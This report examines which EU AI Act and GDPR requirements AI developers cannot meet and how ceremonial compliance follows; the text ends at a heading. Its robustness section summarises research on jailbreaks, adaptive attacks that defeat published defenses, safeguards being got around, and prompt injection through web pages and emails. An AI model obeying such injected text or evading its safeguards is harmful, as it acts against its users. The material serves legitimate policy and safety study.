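# Technical requirements that AI developers cannot meet, and the ceremonial compliance that follows

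## What it means for a requirement to be unmeetable

A requirement is unmeetable if regulated organizations have no known way to satisfy its literal terms, or no known way to show that they have. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) contain several possible examples. One is Article 10 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, as proposed in April 2021 by the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). It required the data sets behind AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A bank with a table of ten thousand old loan applications could at least try to comply by checking each row against the file. A company that built a hiring tool on a large language model would have had to meet the same standard for data covering a large part of the public web.

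Web-scale training means training a model on trillions of words or other items, most of them from the internet. Programs called crawlers copy pages, filters remove duplicates, spam and some harmful material, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) until the model predicts the next word well. Nobody reads more than a small fraction of the text. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives a reported figure of about 300 billion words for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Newer models use far more. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to read 300 billion words. The finished model also has no separate record of each page that an engineer could look up and correct, because the trace of any one page is spread across the parameters.

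### Four senses of "cannot be met"

When a company complains that it cannot meet a rule, it may be describing any of four situations.

A requirement's words may have no settled meaning for the thing they regulate. The computer scientist Liza raised this problem about "free of errors" in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). A language model learns mostly from text that no person has labeled, so there is no answer key to check the text against, and it is unclear what would count as an error. A misspelling in a forum post is an error of a kind, but seeing it helps a model that has to understand misspelled questions. Two duties can also conflict. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose at hand, while the 2021 proposal called for complete data sets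 and set no such limit in that sentence. Gathering more people's records to fill a gap brings a developer closer to having complete data but perhaps further from complying with the GDPR. Most of the conflict disappears if "complete" means complete enough for the purpose.

A requirement can be clear even when nobody knows how to meet it. Article 15 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets two standards of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep behaving correctly under errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attack. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but "resilient", with no such qualifier, against outsiders who try to alter its behavior. Taken literally, the second standard requires a system whose behavior no hostile input can alter, and nobody knows how to build one from a language model. A company could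 dispute that reading, because the same paragraph requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". In another example, from medical robotics, Liza quotes Fiazza, a critic of the 2021 proposal, on data sets that would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases: "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Such requirements can become meetable if someone invents a method.

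Drafters can avoid an unmeetable requirement by asking for adequate safeguards rather than complete prevention. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. For systems not built for that purpose, the ban applies where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider can meet that standard even though a determined user may still get a forbidden image from the system.

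Verification is a separate obstacle, because a developer may satisfy a rule and have no way to prove it. Most of Liza's paper concerns a duty in the 2021 proposal to assess in advance how much data a system needs. That amount depends on how well the model will perform on cases absent from its training data, which existing theory does not predict for deep neural networks, the family that includes language models. Developers therefore choose a size by rule of thumb, such as some multiple of the number of input features, and test afterwards. Liza argues that anyone can claim to have the right amount and that no principled framework exists to check the claim. This argument is somewhat overstated, because a legal duty to assess the amount does not require computing it exactly, and tests on held-out examples give an outsider some evidence. The difficulty still matters legally, because the European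 Union's data protection rules require an organization to comply with their principles and also to "be able to demonstrate compliance".

Sometimes, finally, "cannot" means that the company will not pay. Suppose a person asks a developer to remove their data from a model. The developer can delete every copy it finds in the training set and train the model again from the beginning. The method exists, and it costs a full training run each time. Checking web text by hand is similar. If a reader costs $40,000 a year, one pass through 300 billion words comes to about $400 million, and one pass through ten trillion words to about $13 billion. Those are sums a company can refuse, and perhaps should, but a refusal is a decision. (The readers would also still disagree about what counts as an error, so the money buys less than it seems to.)

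The European Union's GDPR distinguishes impossibility from expense. Under Article 19, an organization that corrects or erases personal data must inform everyone to whom it passed the data, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". The duty to tell other organizations about an erasure request for published data also depends on available technology and cost. The central duty to erase, in Article 17(1), has exceptions for such things as freedom of expression and legal claims but no clause of that kind, although the drafters evidently knew how to allow for cost.

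This report calls a rule unmeetable if its terms are contradictory or undefined, if no known method satisfies it, or if nobody can verify that anyone has satisfied it. A rule is not unmeetable just because it is expensive to meet. Whether a rule is unmeetable can depend on how a regulator defines its terms. For example, providing error-free data would be a routine engineering task if "error" meant a corrupted file, but no known method would achieve it if "error" meant any false statement.

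The reason a company fails to meet a requirement affects what it can fairly be blamed for. If a term has no settled meaning, the company has to choose an interpretation, and observers can ask whether it chose one that serves the rule's purpose or just the one that costs least to meet. If no method exists for meeting the requirement, the company is at fault only if it claims to have met it. If compliance cannot be verified, the company can still report what it tested and what remains unknown, so an unqualified certificate should raise suspicion. If the company objects to the cost, it should explain that cost, which it can avoid doing by calling the requirement "impossible."

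Whether a requirement can be met by "any known method" also depends on what the developer chooses to build. Web-scale training is a choice, and a smaller model trained on a curated collection might come much closer to what Article 10 first demanded. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) describes the Act as built at its core on Europe's product safety regime. Under product safety law, a manufacturer that cannot make a machine safe is not exempt and must keep it off the market. On this view, a developer that cannot comply is only unable to do so with the product it wants to sell. Companies can reasonably reply that a rule no product of a given kind could pass amounts to a ban, and that the Act already has a separate list of bans, which does not include language models. Lawmakers are therefore unlikely to have meant Article 10 as a ban. This supports a milder reading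 of the rule, but it does not justify ignoring it.

### The rules, whom they bind and from when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It binds providers, the companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Others belong to products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

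The EU AI Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems (the definition is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page). Large language models are the usual example. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", roughly the possibility of serious harm across the EU market, and adds further duties. The Commission is reviewing that higher threshold.

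The AI Act dates in this table follow the Omnibus and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data governance; relevant and sufficiently representative data, free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
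| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Same dates as Article 10 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |
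| GDPR, Articles 5, 16 and 17 | Organizations that decide why and how to process personal data | Accuracy, correction and erasure | 25 May 2018 |

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The European Union's legislators said they did this because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They did not concede that anyone was unable to comply. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

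The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases that status on whether the product is an AI system and what purpose its provider intends for it. A language model offered for general use has none of the listed high-risk purposes. Its developer must describe the training content under the European Commission's *Article 53*, but that article does not require the content to be accurate. If another company builds the model into a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, that company becomes the provider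 of a high-risk system and must comply with Article 10, although it may never have seen the web text used to train the model. Article 53 addresses this only in part, by requiring the model's developer to supply information that lets such customers "comply with their obligations". Article 10 does not specify whether the original web text counts as part of the hiring tool's own training data.

Whether a requirement can be met depends on its wording as much as its scope. Before adoption, lawmakers added "to the best extent possible" to the 2021 demand that data sets be "free of errors", so the rule in force is no longer unmeetable as written. But the non-binding summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page still describes the data sets as "free of errors", without the qualifier. A compliance officer who read only the summary would think the law still required the impossible.

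Article 55 also avoids an absolute requirement. Providers must test their models adversarially "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", according to RGPD's reproduction of the text, *Article 55*, so they must look for risks and act on them but need not guarantee a result. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* nonetheless identifies legal problems in both Article 15 and Article 55, and possible difficulties in implementing them given recent machine learning research.

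### Ceremonial compliance and how to recognize it

An organization that faces a rule it cannot satisfy may lobby against it, leave the market, admit the shortfall, spend money to get as close as it can, or produce the outward signs of compliance. The last of these is ceremonial compliance, in which the organization adopts policies, documents, offices and audits without the change in practice or outcome that the rule is meant to produce. The term does not imply bad faith, since staff may believe in the policies they write.

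When no company can meet a requirement, checking whether a company met it cannot distinguish sincere from ceremonial compliance. An observer can still check whether the company did the part within its power and told the truth about the rest. Evidence of ceremonial compliance includes engineers working exactly as they did before the policy appeared, a document too vague for an outsider to check any claim in it, and certification of a result that the company has no means of measuring. Evidence against it includes a change in practice that came after the rule took effect and did not occur at similar firms outside its reach, as well as acts that set the company back, such as delaying a product, discarding a data set or publishing a failure. A thick file of documents is weak evidence either way, since sincere compliance also generates paperwork.

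A gap between policy and practice at an AI developer does not establish that an impossible requirement caused it, because such gaps can also open where a rule is easy to meet. In June and July 2026, Ethisphere, a firm that sells compliance services, asked 134 mostly large organizations how their ethics and compliance teams use AI. Written AI policies existed at 85% of them, but only 32% monitored or audited the use of AI tools and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Any of these organizations could keep a log of AI use if it chose to. The gap could be ceremonial compliance, but it could equally be delay, with the policy written first and the monitoring to follow, since the high-risk duties on users of AI systems that Ethisphere had in mind do not apply until December 2027. The answers also come from the teams themselves.

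Connecting unmeetable requirements to ceremonial compliance requires technical results on what developers can achieve, organizational theory, legal texts and the history of their interpretation, and statistics and filings from older mandates outside AI. It also requires audits of what AI companies publish, interviews with their staff, and enforcement records. Cases in which a seemingly impossible rule changed practice anyway matter as much as cases in which it produced only paperwork.

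## What technical results show about data, deletion and robustness

### Error-free and complete data

Apertus is a language model that two Swiss universities and a Swiss supercomputing center released in September 2025. It is a good test case because its developers tried to comply with the EU's data rules and published their data, code and methods. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. At about three quarters of an English word per token, that is about 11.25 trillion words. If each person read 30 million words a year, as in the GPT-3 example, reading the data once would take about 375,000 person-years.

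Sampling is the obvious way to save money. Suppose an inspector draws 4,000 documents at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a share p of all documents is faulty, the chance of drawing n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such luck is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 4,000, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.075% of the documents are faulty. In a collection of 10 billion documents, that still allows 7.5 million faulty ones. (Chinese guidance on generative AI also uses samples of 4,000, with a pass mark below 100%.)

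A bigger sample lowers this limit but doesn't bring it to zero. If only one of the 10 billion documents were faulty, the chance of finding it would equal the share of the collection inspected, so a 95% chance would require inspecting 9.5 billion documents. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every fault they see. If they miss half, the 7.5 million becomes 15 million.

Even small, carefully checked datasets contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten test sets that researchers had relied on for years, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and paid workers to review them. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues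 checked MMLU questions by hand. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers use to compare language models, and they estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error. These datasets had answer keys and were small enough for people to check. Web text has no answer key, so the percentages do not carry over to it, but there is little reason to expect unchecked text to be cleaner.

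Developers of large models rely on automated filters instead. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained classifiers (programs that score documents) to recognize toxic text in nine languages, and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. The share removed is the same whether 1% or 10% of a language's documents are toxic. The other 1,800 or so languages had no toxicity filter. To remove personal data, they searched for patterns that match email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, which leaves in people's names and whatever the page says about them. They skipped this step for code and mathematics, where the patterns often match text that isn't personal data.

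None of these filters checks for false statements, and neither do the quality filters that sort much of the data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a quality filter for the model's second version. It uses a classifier trained on examples of useful text and of fluent text with little use, and keeps the tenth of documents in each language that the classifier rates highest. The team also admitted a new source of text only if it improved results in a small trial, in which it replaced 30% of the data in the final phase of training. In practice, then, good data means data that raises the model's test scores, and a well-written page with a wrong date passes easily.

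Even a filter designed to remove errors would miss many of them. Suppose 1% of 10 billion documents were faulty, and a filter caught 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would miss a million faulty documents and discard 99 million good ones.

"Free of errors" has no settled meaning for web text, as Liza argued, and the sampling figures show that no affordable check could prove compliance even under a strict definition. The softer wording in force avoids most of these problems and requires completeness only "in view of the intended purpose". *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out this wording for the people drafting technical standards.

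That reference to purpose gives "complete" a meaning. A tool for ranking applicants for nursing jobs in Belgium has a population that one can describe, so an auditor could notice that the data contain no applicants over 55. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so nothing determines what its data should cover. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical small models on different collections of text. Their own collection, rich in research papers, government documents and code, gave the best results on tests of academic knowledge. It did significantly worse than ordinary web text on three tests of everyday common sense, possibly because it contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. Whether the lack of such text is a gap depends on what someone wants the model for. Liza adds that nobody can evaluate whether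 a data set is complete if they cannot calculate how much data a model needs.

### Deleting a person's data from a model

The clearest trace a page leaves in a finished model is memorization, where the model can continue a passage from its training data word for word. Carlini and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) by giving models the openings of training passages and comparing the continuations with the originals. Larger models memorized more, and models were more likely to reproduce a passage verbatim if it appeared many times in the data. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

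Developers can reduce memorization during training. The Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves out about 2% of tokens when it scores the model's predictions. The model reads those tokens but never learns to predict them at that point in the passage, so it tends to make mistakes when it tries to recite the text. To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from old books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They found that it suppressed verbatim recall even after 128 exposures, with little effect on the model's other abilities. However, the method mostly prevents a model from repeating exact wording, and a person who asks for deletion usually cares about a fact, such as an old conviction. A model can learn a fact from several pages without memorizing any of them.

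Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise during training so that no single item can change the resulting model by more than a set amount. Google used it in September 2025 for VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, and judged the result about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone who appears on hundreds of pages gets much weaker protection than someone who appears on one.

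Once training is over, exact removal means producing a model that could have come from training without the person's data. The sure way to do this is to retrain the whole model. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the larger Apertus model (70 billion parameters). The original run used up to 4,096 specialized chips. A developer could retrain once a year for all the requests received, which reduces the computation per person but is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's demand for erasure "without undue delay". In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a design that needs less computation. It divides the data among several separate models and combines their predictions, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. Each model then learns from less data, which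 can reduce accuracy.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model, typically with a short period of extra training to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving everything else. In tests, much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge has been recoverable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning by rounding their parameters to four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general usefulness showed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards, probably because these methods change the parameters so little that rounding cancels the change. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger similarly found that a little further training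 restored 88% of the original accuracy on facts that a model had supposedly lost.

Keeping material out of the training data works better than trying to remove its effects afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of several models. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But the developer has to know what to exclude before training begins, and most deletion requests arrive later.

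Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training with a given record and training without it can produce the same final parameters. If so, nobody can prove that a model has unlearned something just by inspecting it. A developer who retrains can show an auditor the logs and the data, but one who uses approximate unlearning can show only that particular tests failed to recover the information.

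Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the documentation page for the smaller of the two current models, is unusually frank about how the project handles all this. The developers respond to deletion requests by updating the filters on their training data, and they undertake to release new model weights (the parameters in downloadable form) at least twice a year. They provide no filter on the model's output, and they urge users to download the new weights every six months. One weakness is that version 1.5 is a continuation of version 1.0. A filter added in between would have kept a person's pages out of the later training, but the later training started from parameters that had already learned from those pages. Further training may weaken the trace, but it does not guarantee removal. Nor can the developers recall old copies, and users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September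 2026, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Developers can remove data exactly from their own models, but doing so is expensive. Approximate removal is affordable, but so far no one can verify that it has worked. No technical method of deletion exists for copies on other people's computers.

### Accuracy about people

Language models also produce statements about people that appear nowhere in their training data. The GDPR requires organizations to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and complaints have tested how this requirement applies to chatbots.

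Language models make false statements partly for statistical reasons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) explains this using birthdays. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. That share is a good estimate of the probability that a birthday question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that has learned the overall statistics of its data well will still answer these questions with dates, because dates usually follow such questions, but it can't tell which date is right. The paper concludes that such a model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

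That result concerns arbitrary facts and applies to a model straight after its main training, when its probabilities still match the data closely. It also assumes that the model gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues say that false statements are not inevitable, because a model can decline, and they blame the usual tests for giving no credit to "I don't know". In a comparison OpenAI published alongside the paper, its older o4-mini model answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined. A newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the rest.

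Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They imagine a list of all possible language models and construct a set of correct answers such that each model gets at least one wrong, so no model can be right about every computable question. This is true, but the same argument applies to every other computer program, and it has little bearing on whether a company can avoid giving the wrong birthday for a particular person. A system that looked people up in a checked database and declined to answer when it found no entry would make almost no false statements about them, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot.

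Nobody knows how to build a general model that answers every question about every person without ever being wrong. But developers can meet a duty to take reasonable steps. They can train models to decline to answer when their confidence is low, connect them to reliable records, and block a false claim after someone reports it. Blocking is the weakest of these measures because it leaves the parameters that produced the claim unchanged.

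### Resistance to hostile inputs

Research on robustness began mostly with images, where the term has a precise meaning. The system should still recognize a picture after an attacker changes each pixel by up to a small fixed amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this can be mathematically guaranteed for small enough changes. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached only 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small pictures, and projected that accuracy would level off near 90% even with enormous amounts of computation. People also level off near 90% on the altered images because some no longer show what the label says, so even under this precise definition a score of 100% would not be meaningful.

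Text has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel, because one added word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Theorists have still produced impossibility results. Wolf and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that if a model assigns any probability to a bad behavior, however small, some inputs will make that behavior likely, and longer inputs can make it likelier. They assume that the model is a mixture of distinguishable well-behaved and badly behaved parts, and that inputs can be any length. The result would not apply if training removed the behavior completely, but no known training method does this reliably.

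In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no efficient filter on user prompts can distinguish every harmful prompt from harmless ones. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions and applies when the filter has much less computing power than the model it protects. It leaves open what a developer could do by working on the model's internals.

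Both results address whether a successful attack exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find one. Most security decisions depend on that time, and the experimental evidence about it is mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. The UK government's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the effort required differed greatly. For one category of biological misuse, experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

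In a prompt injection attack, a web page or email contains instructions that a model follows as if they came from its user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in late 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that the problem may never go away entirely. Database software can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model receives both as one stream of tokens. The centre advised designing systems so that a successful attack does limited damage. Developers drew similar conclusions in the same period. OpenAI wrote of its own web browser that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time in internal tests, and called even that rate a meaningful risk.

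A developer can get firm guarantees by restricting what the product does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes such a system. An ordinary program surrounds the model and controls where information can go, so text from a web page cannot trigger a forbidden action, however the model interprets it. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The guarantee covers only the actions that someone thought to forbid, and the model could still give its user a misleading summary of the page.

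If Article 15 is read literally, even a developer who met the standard would struggle to prove it, because one failed attack doesn't show that others would fail. Under the milder reading, developers can comply, but some will have to give up features to do so.

### The claim that copyrighted material is indispensable

The best-known claim of impossibility from an AI company concerns copyright and appears in OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) to a committee of the UK House of Lords. OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model trained only on public domain books and drawings more than a century old would not "meet the needs of today's citizens".

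Taken literally, OpenAI's claim is nearly trivial, because most openly licensed text is also copyrighted. The author of a Creative Commons textbook, for example, keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission to use the book. The harder question is whether a developer can train a good model on material it has permission to use. OpenAI leaves out that possibility when it makes the comparison with century-old books, although it mentions a licensing deal with the Associated Press later in the same answer. OpenAI also held that copyright law does not forbid training, so it was not admitting to a breach.

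Two projects have since tested how much a developer can achieve under stricter rules. Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. It comes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, computer code and transcripts of online videos. Much of the selection took human effort. For web pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of the web for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the license covered everything on the site. They excluded text written by other language models, because its legal status is unsettled if those models were trained on unlicensed material. They still could not rule out mistakes, because people often repost other people's work under a license they had no right to grant.

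They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. The first beat earlier models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on code. The second was competitive with Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023. Both trailed Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, on most tests. Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison does not separate the effect of licensing from that of 18 or 36 times as much training. Longer training on the same collection would run short of text, since the two-trillion-token run already repeated some sources up to 16 times.

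Apertus follows a weaker rule on a larger scale. Its developers excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may copy. They checked these files in January 2025 and applied the opt-outs retroactively, so if a site had opted out in 2024, they also excluded its pages from 2015. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. Where they could find no such file, they treated the text as usable. Apertus therefore learned from a great deal of copyrighted text whose owners had not objected, so it does not refute OpenAI's sentence, but it is good evidence that respecting objections is practical.

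Opt-out filtering was harder for images. For one large collection of web pages with pictures, Xu and colleagues compared two rules. Removing sites known to have opted out discarded about 2% of the data, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt file they had on record would have discarded about 96%. They chose the first rule. Some other image collections had kept only the address of the hosting service or the name of another dataset, so the team could not tell which website a picture came from and recorded that opt-out filtering was "not technically available". Whoever assembled those collections had discarded the original addresses. Future collections can avoid this problem by keeping them, and the team now prefers text sources that do.

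The remaining gap in performance is large. Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on several base models, which have not had the final training that turns them into assistants. "Fully open" models come with their training data and code, while "open-weight" models come with only the parameters. Each of the first two score columns averages six tests, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. Scores are percentages.

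| Base model | Parameters | Type | General language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | Fully open | 68.1 | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | Fully open | 69.8 | 47.3 | 43.8 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | Fully open | 70.8 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | Fully open | 67.7 | 51.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | Open-weight | 73.3 | 67.7 | 78.0 |

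Apertus 1.5 has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3.5, but is a few points behind it in general language understanding and far behind in factual knowledge. Proprietary models are further ahead. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

Opt-outs probably don't explain much of this. Other fully open models score about the same as Apertus. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but a loss in specialized fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. Money and experience probably matter more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute part of the first version's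 weakness in mathematics and code to the lack of a later training stage that most competitors had used. For version 1.5, the team gave the larger model half the planned training to free computers for its next project. Data restrictions may still play some part. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data, which affects performance.

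The Apertus developers also relied on models that had not followed the Apertus rules. They used Qwen models to judge Apertus's answers during its final training, and Alibaba does not publish the full training data for those models. Some of the first version's example answers also came from other language models. A strict version of the permission rule, like the one behind the Common Pile, would exclude such answers, and nobody has yet trained a model near the frontier under such a strict rule.

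OpenAI's claim therefore holds only in a narrow form. No public evidence shows that a developer can match the leading models using only material it has permission to use, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders saying that competing with them is not the aim. OpenAI's claim about citizens' needs has weaker support. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving the automated translation of its administrative documents to Apertus, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested the model for answering residents' questions, has not used it for clients because too much of its output was unsupported by the sources it was given. A developer in OpenAI's position would have to pay for licenses to train with permission, and perhaps accept a weaker product. OpenAI's evidence to the Lords did not estimate what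 this would cost.

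## What the theory of decoupling predicts

A developer that cannot guarantee error-free data, or prove that it has deleted someone from a model, still faces regulators, customers and investors who may expect both. Sociologists developed a theory about organizations in this kind of position by looking at schools, hospitals and government agencies. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, set out the version that most later work builds on. Their paper presents six theoretical propositions and many short examples, but no data.

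### Why organizations adopt structures that do not guide their work

An organization's formal structure is its chart of departments and positions, plus the written goals and policies that connect them. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that research inside organizations kept finding that staff often broke the rules, many decisions came to nothing, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. These findings contradicted the standard explanation, which goes back to Max Weber, that organizations adopt elaborate structures because these coordinate complicated work better than anything else. If the formal structure doesn't control the work, its growth needs another explanation.

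Their explanation is that modern societies supply ready-made ideas about how a proper organization does things, which they called rationalized myths. A myth in this sense may be true. It presents a social purpose as a technical matter with a correct procedure, and people take the procedure for granted without checking whether it works in the case at hand. Personnel departments, safety programs and accounting methods are examples. Laws, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence push organizations to adopt them.

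An organization that does so gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as proper and are less likely to question its conduct. Legitimacy also helps it obtain other resources, such as loans, grants and customers. In one of the paper's examples, a company produces econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Similarly, No Smoking signs help protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

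But the organization also has work to do, and institutional rules apply to whole categories of cases, while technical problems differ from one case to the next. For example, a sick worker has to see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and it matters less whether the treatment works. Rules from different parts of society can also conflict. The GDPR's limit on personal data, for instance, conflicted with the 2021 proposal's demand for complete data sets.

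Meyer and Rowan wrote about rules that fit the work badly or make it less efficient. None of their examples is a rule that no organization could meet, so applying their argument to unmeetable rules is an inference. It seems a reasonable one, because a company that can never satisfy a rule has even more reason to keep its official structure separate from its results. The situations still differ, since a hospital that quietly departs from an unsuitable protocol may treat its patients better for it, while a developer facing an unmeetable rule falls short of the rule whatever it does.

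### Four partial solutions, and decoupling

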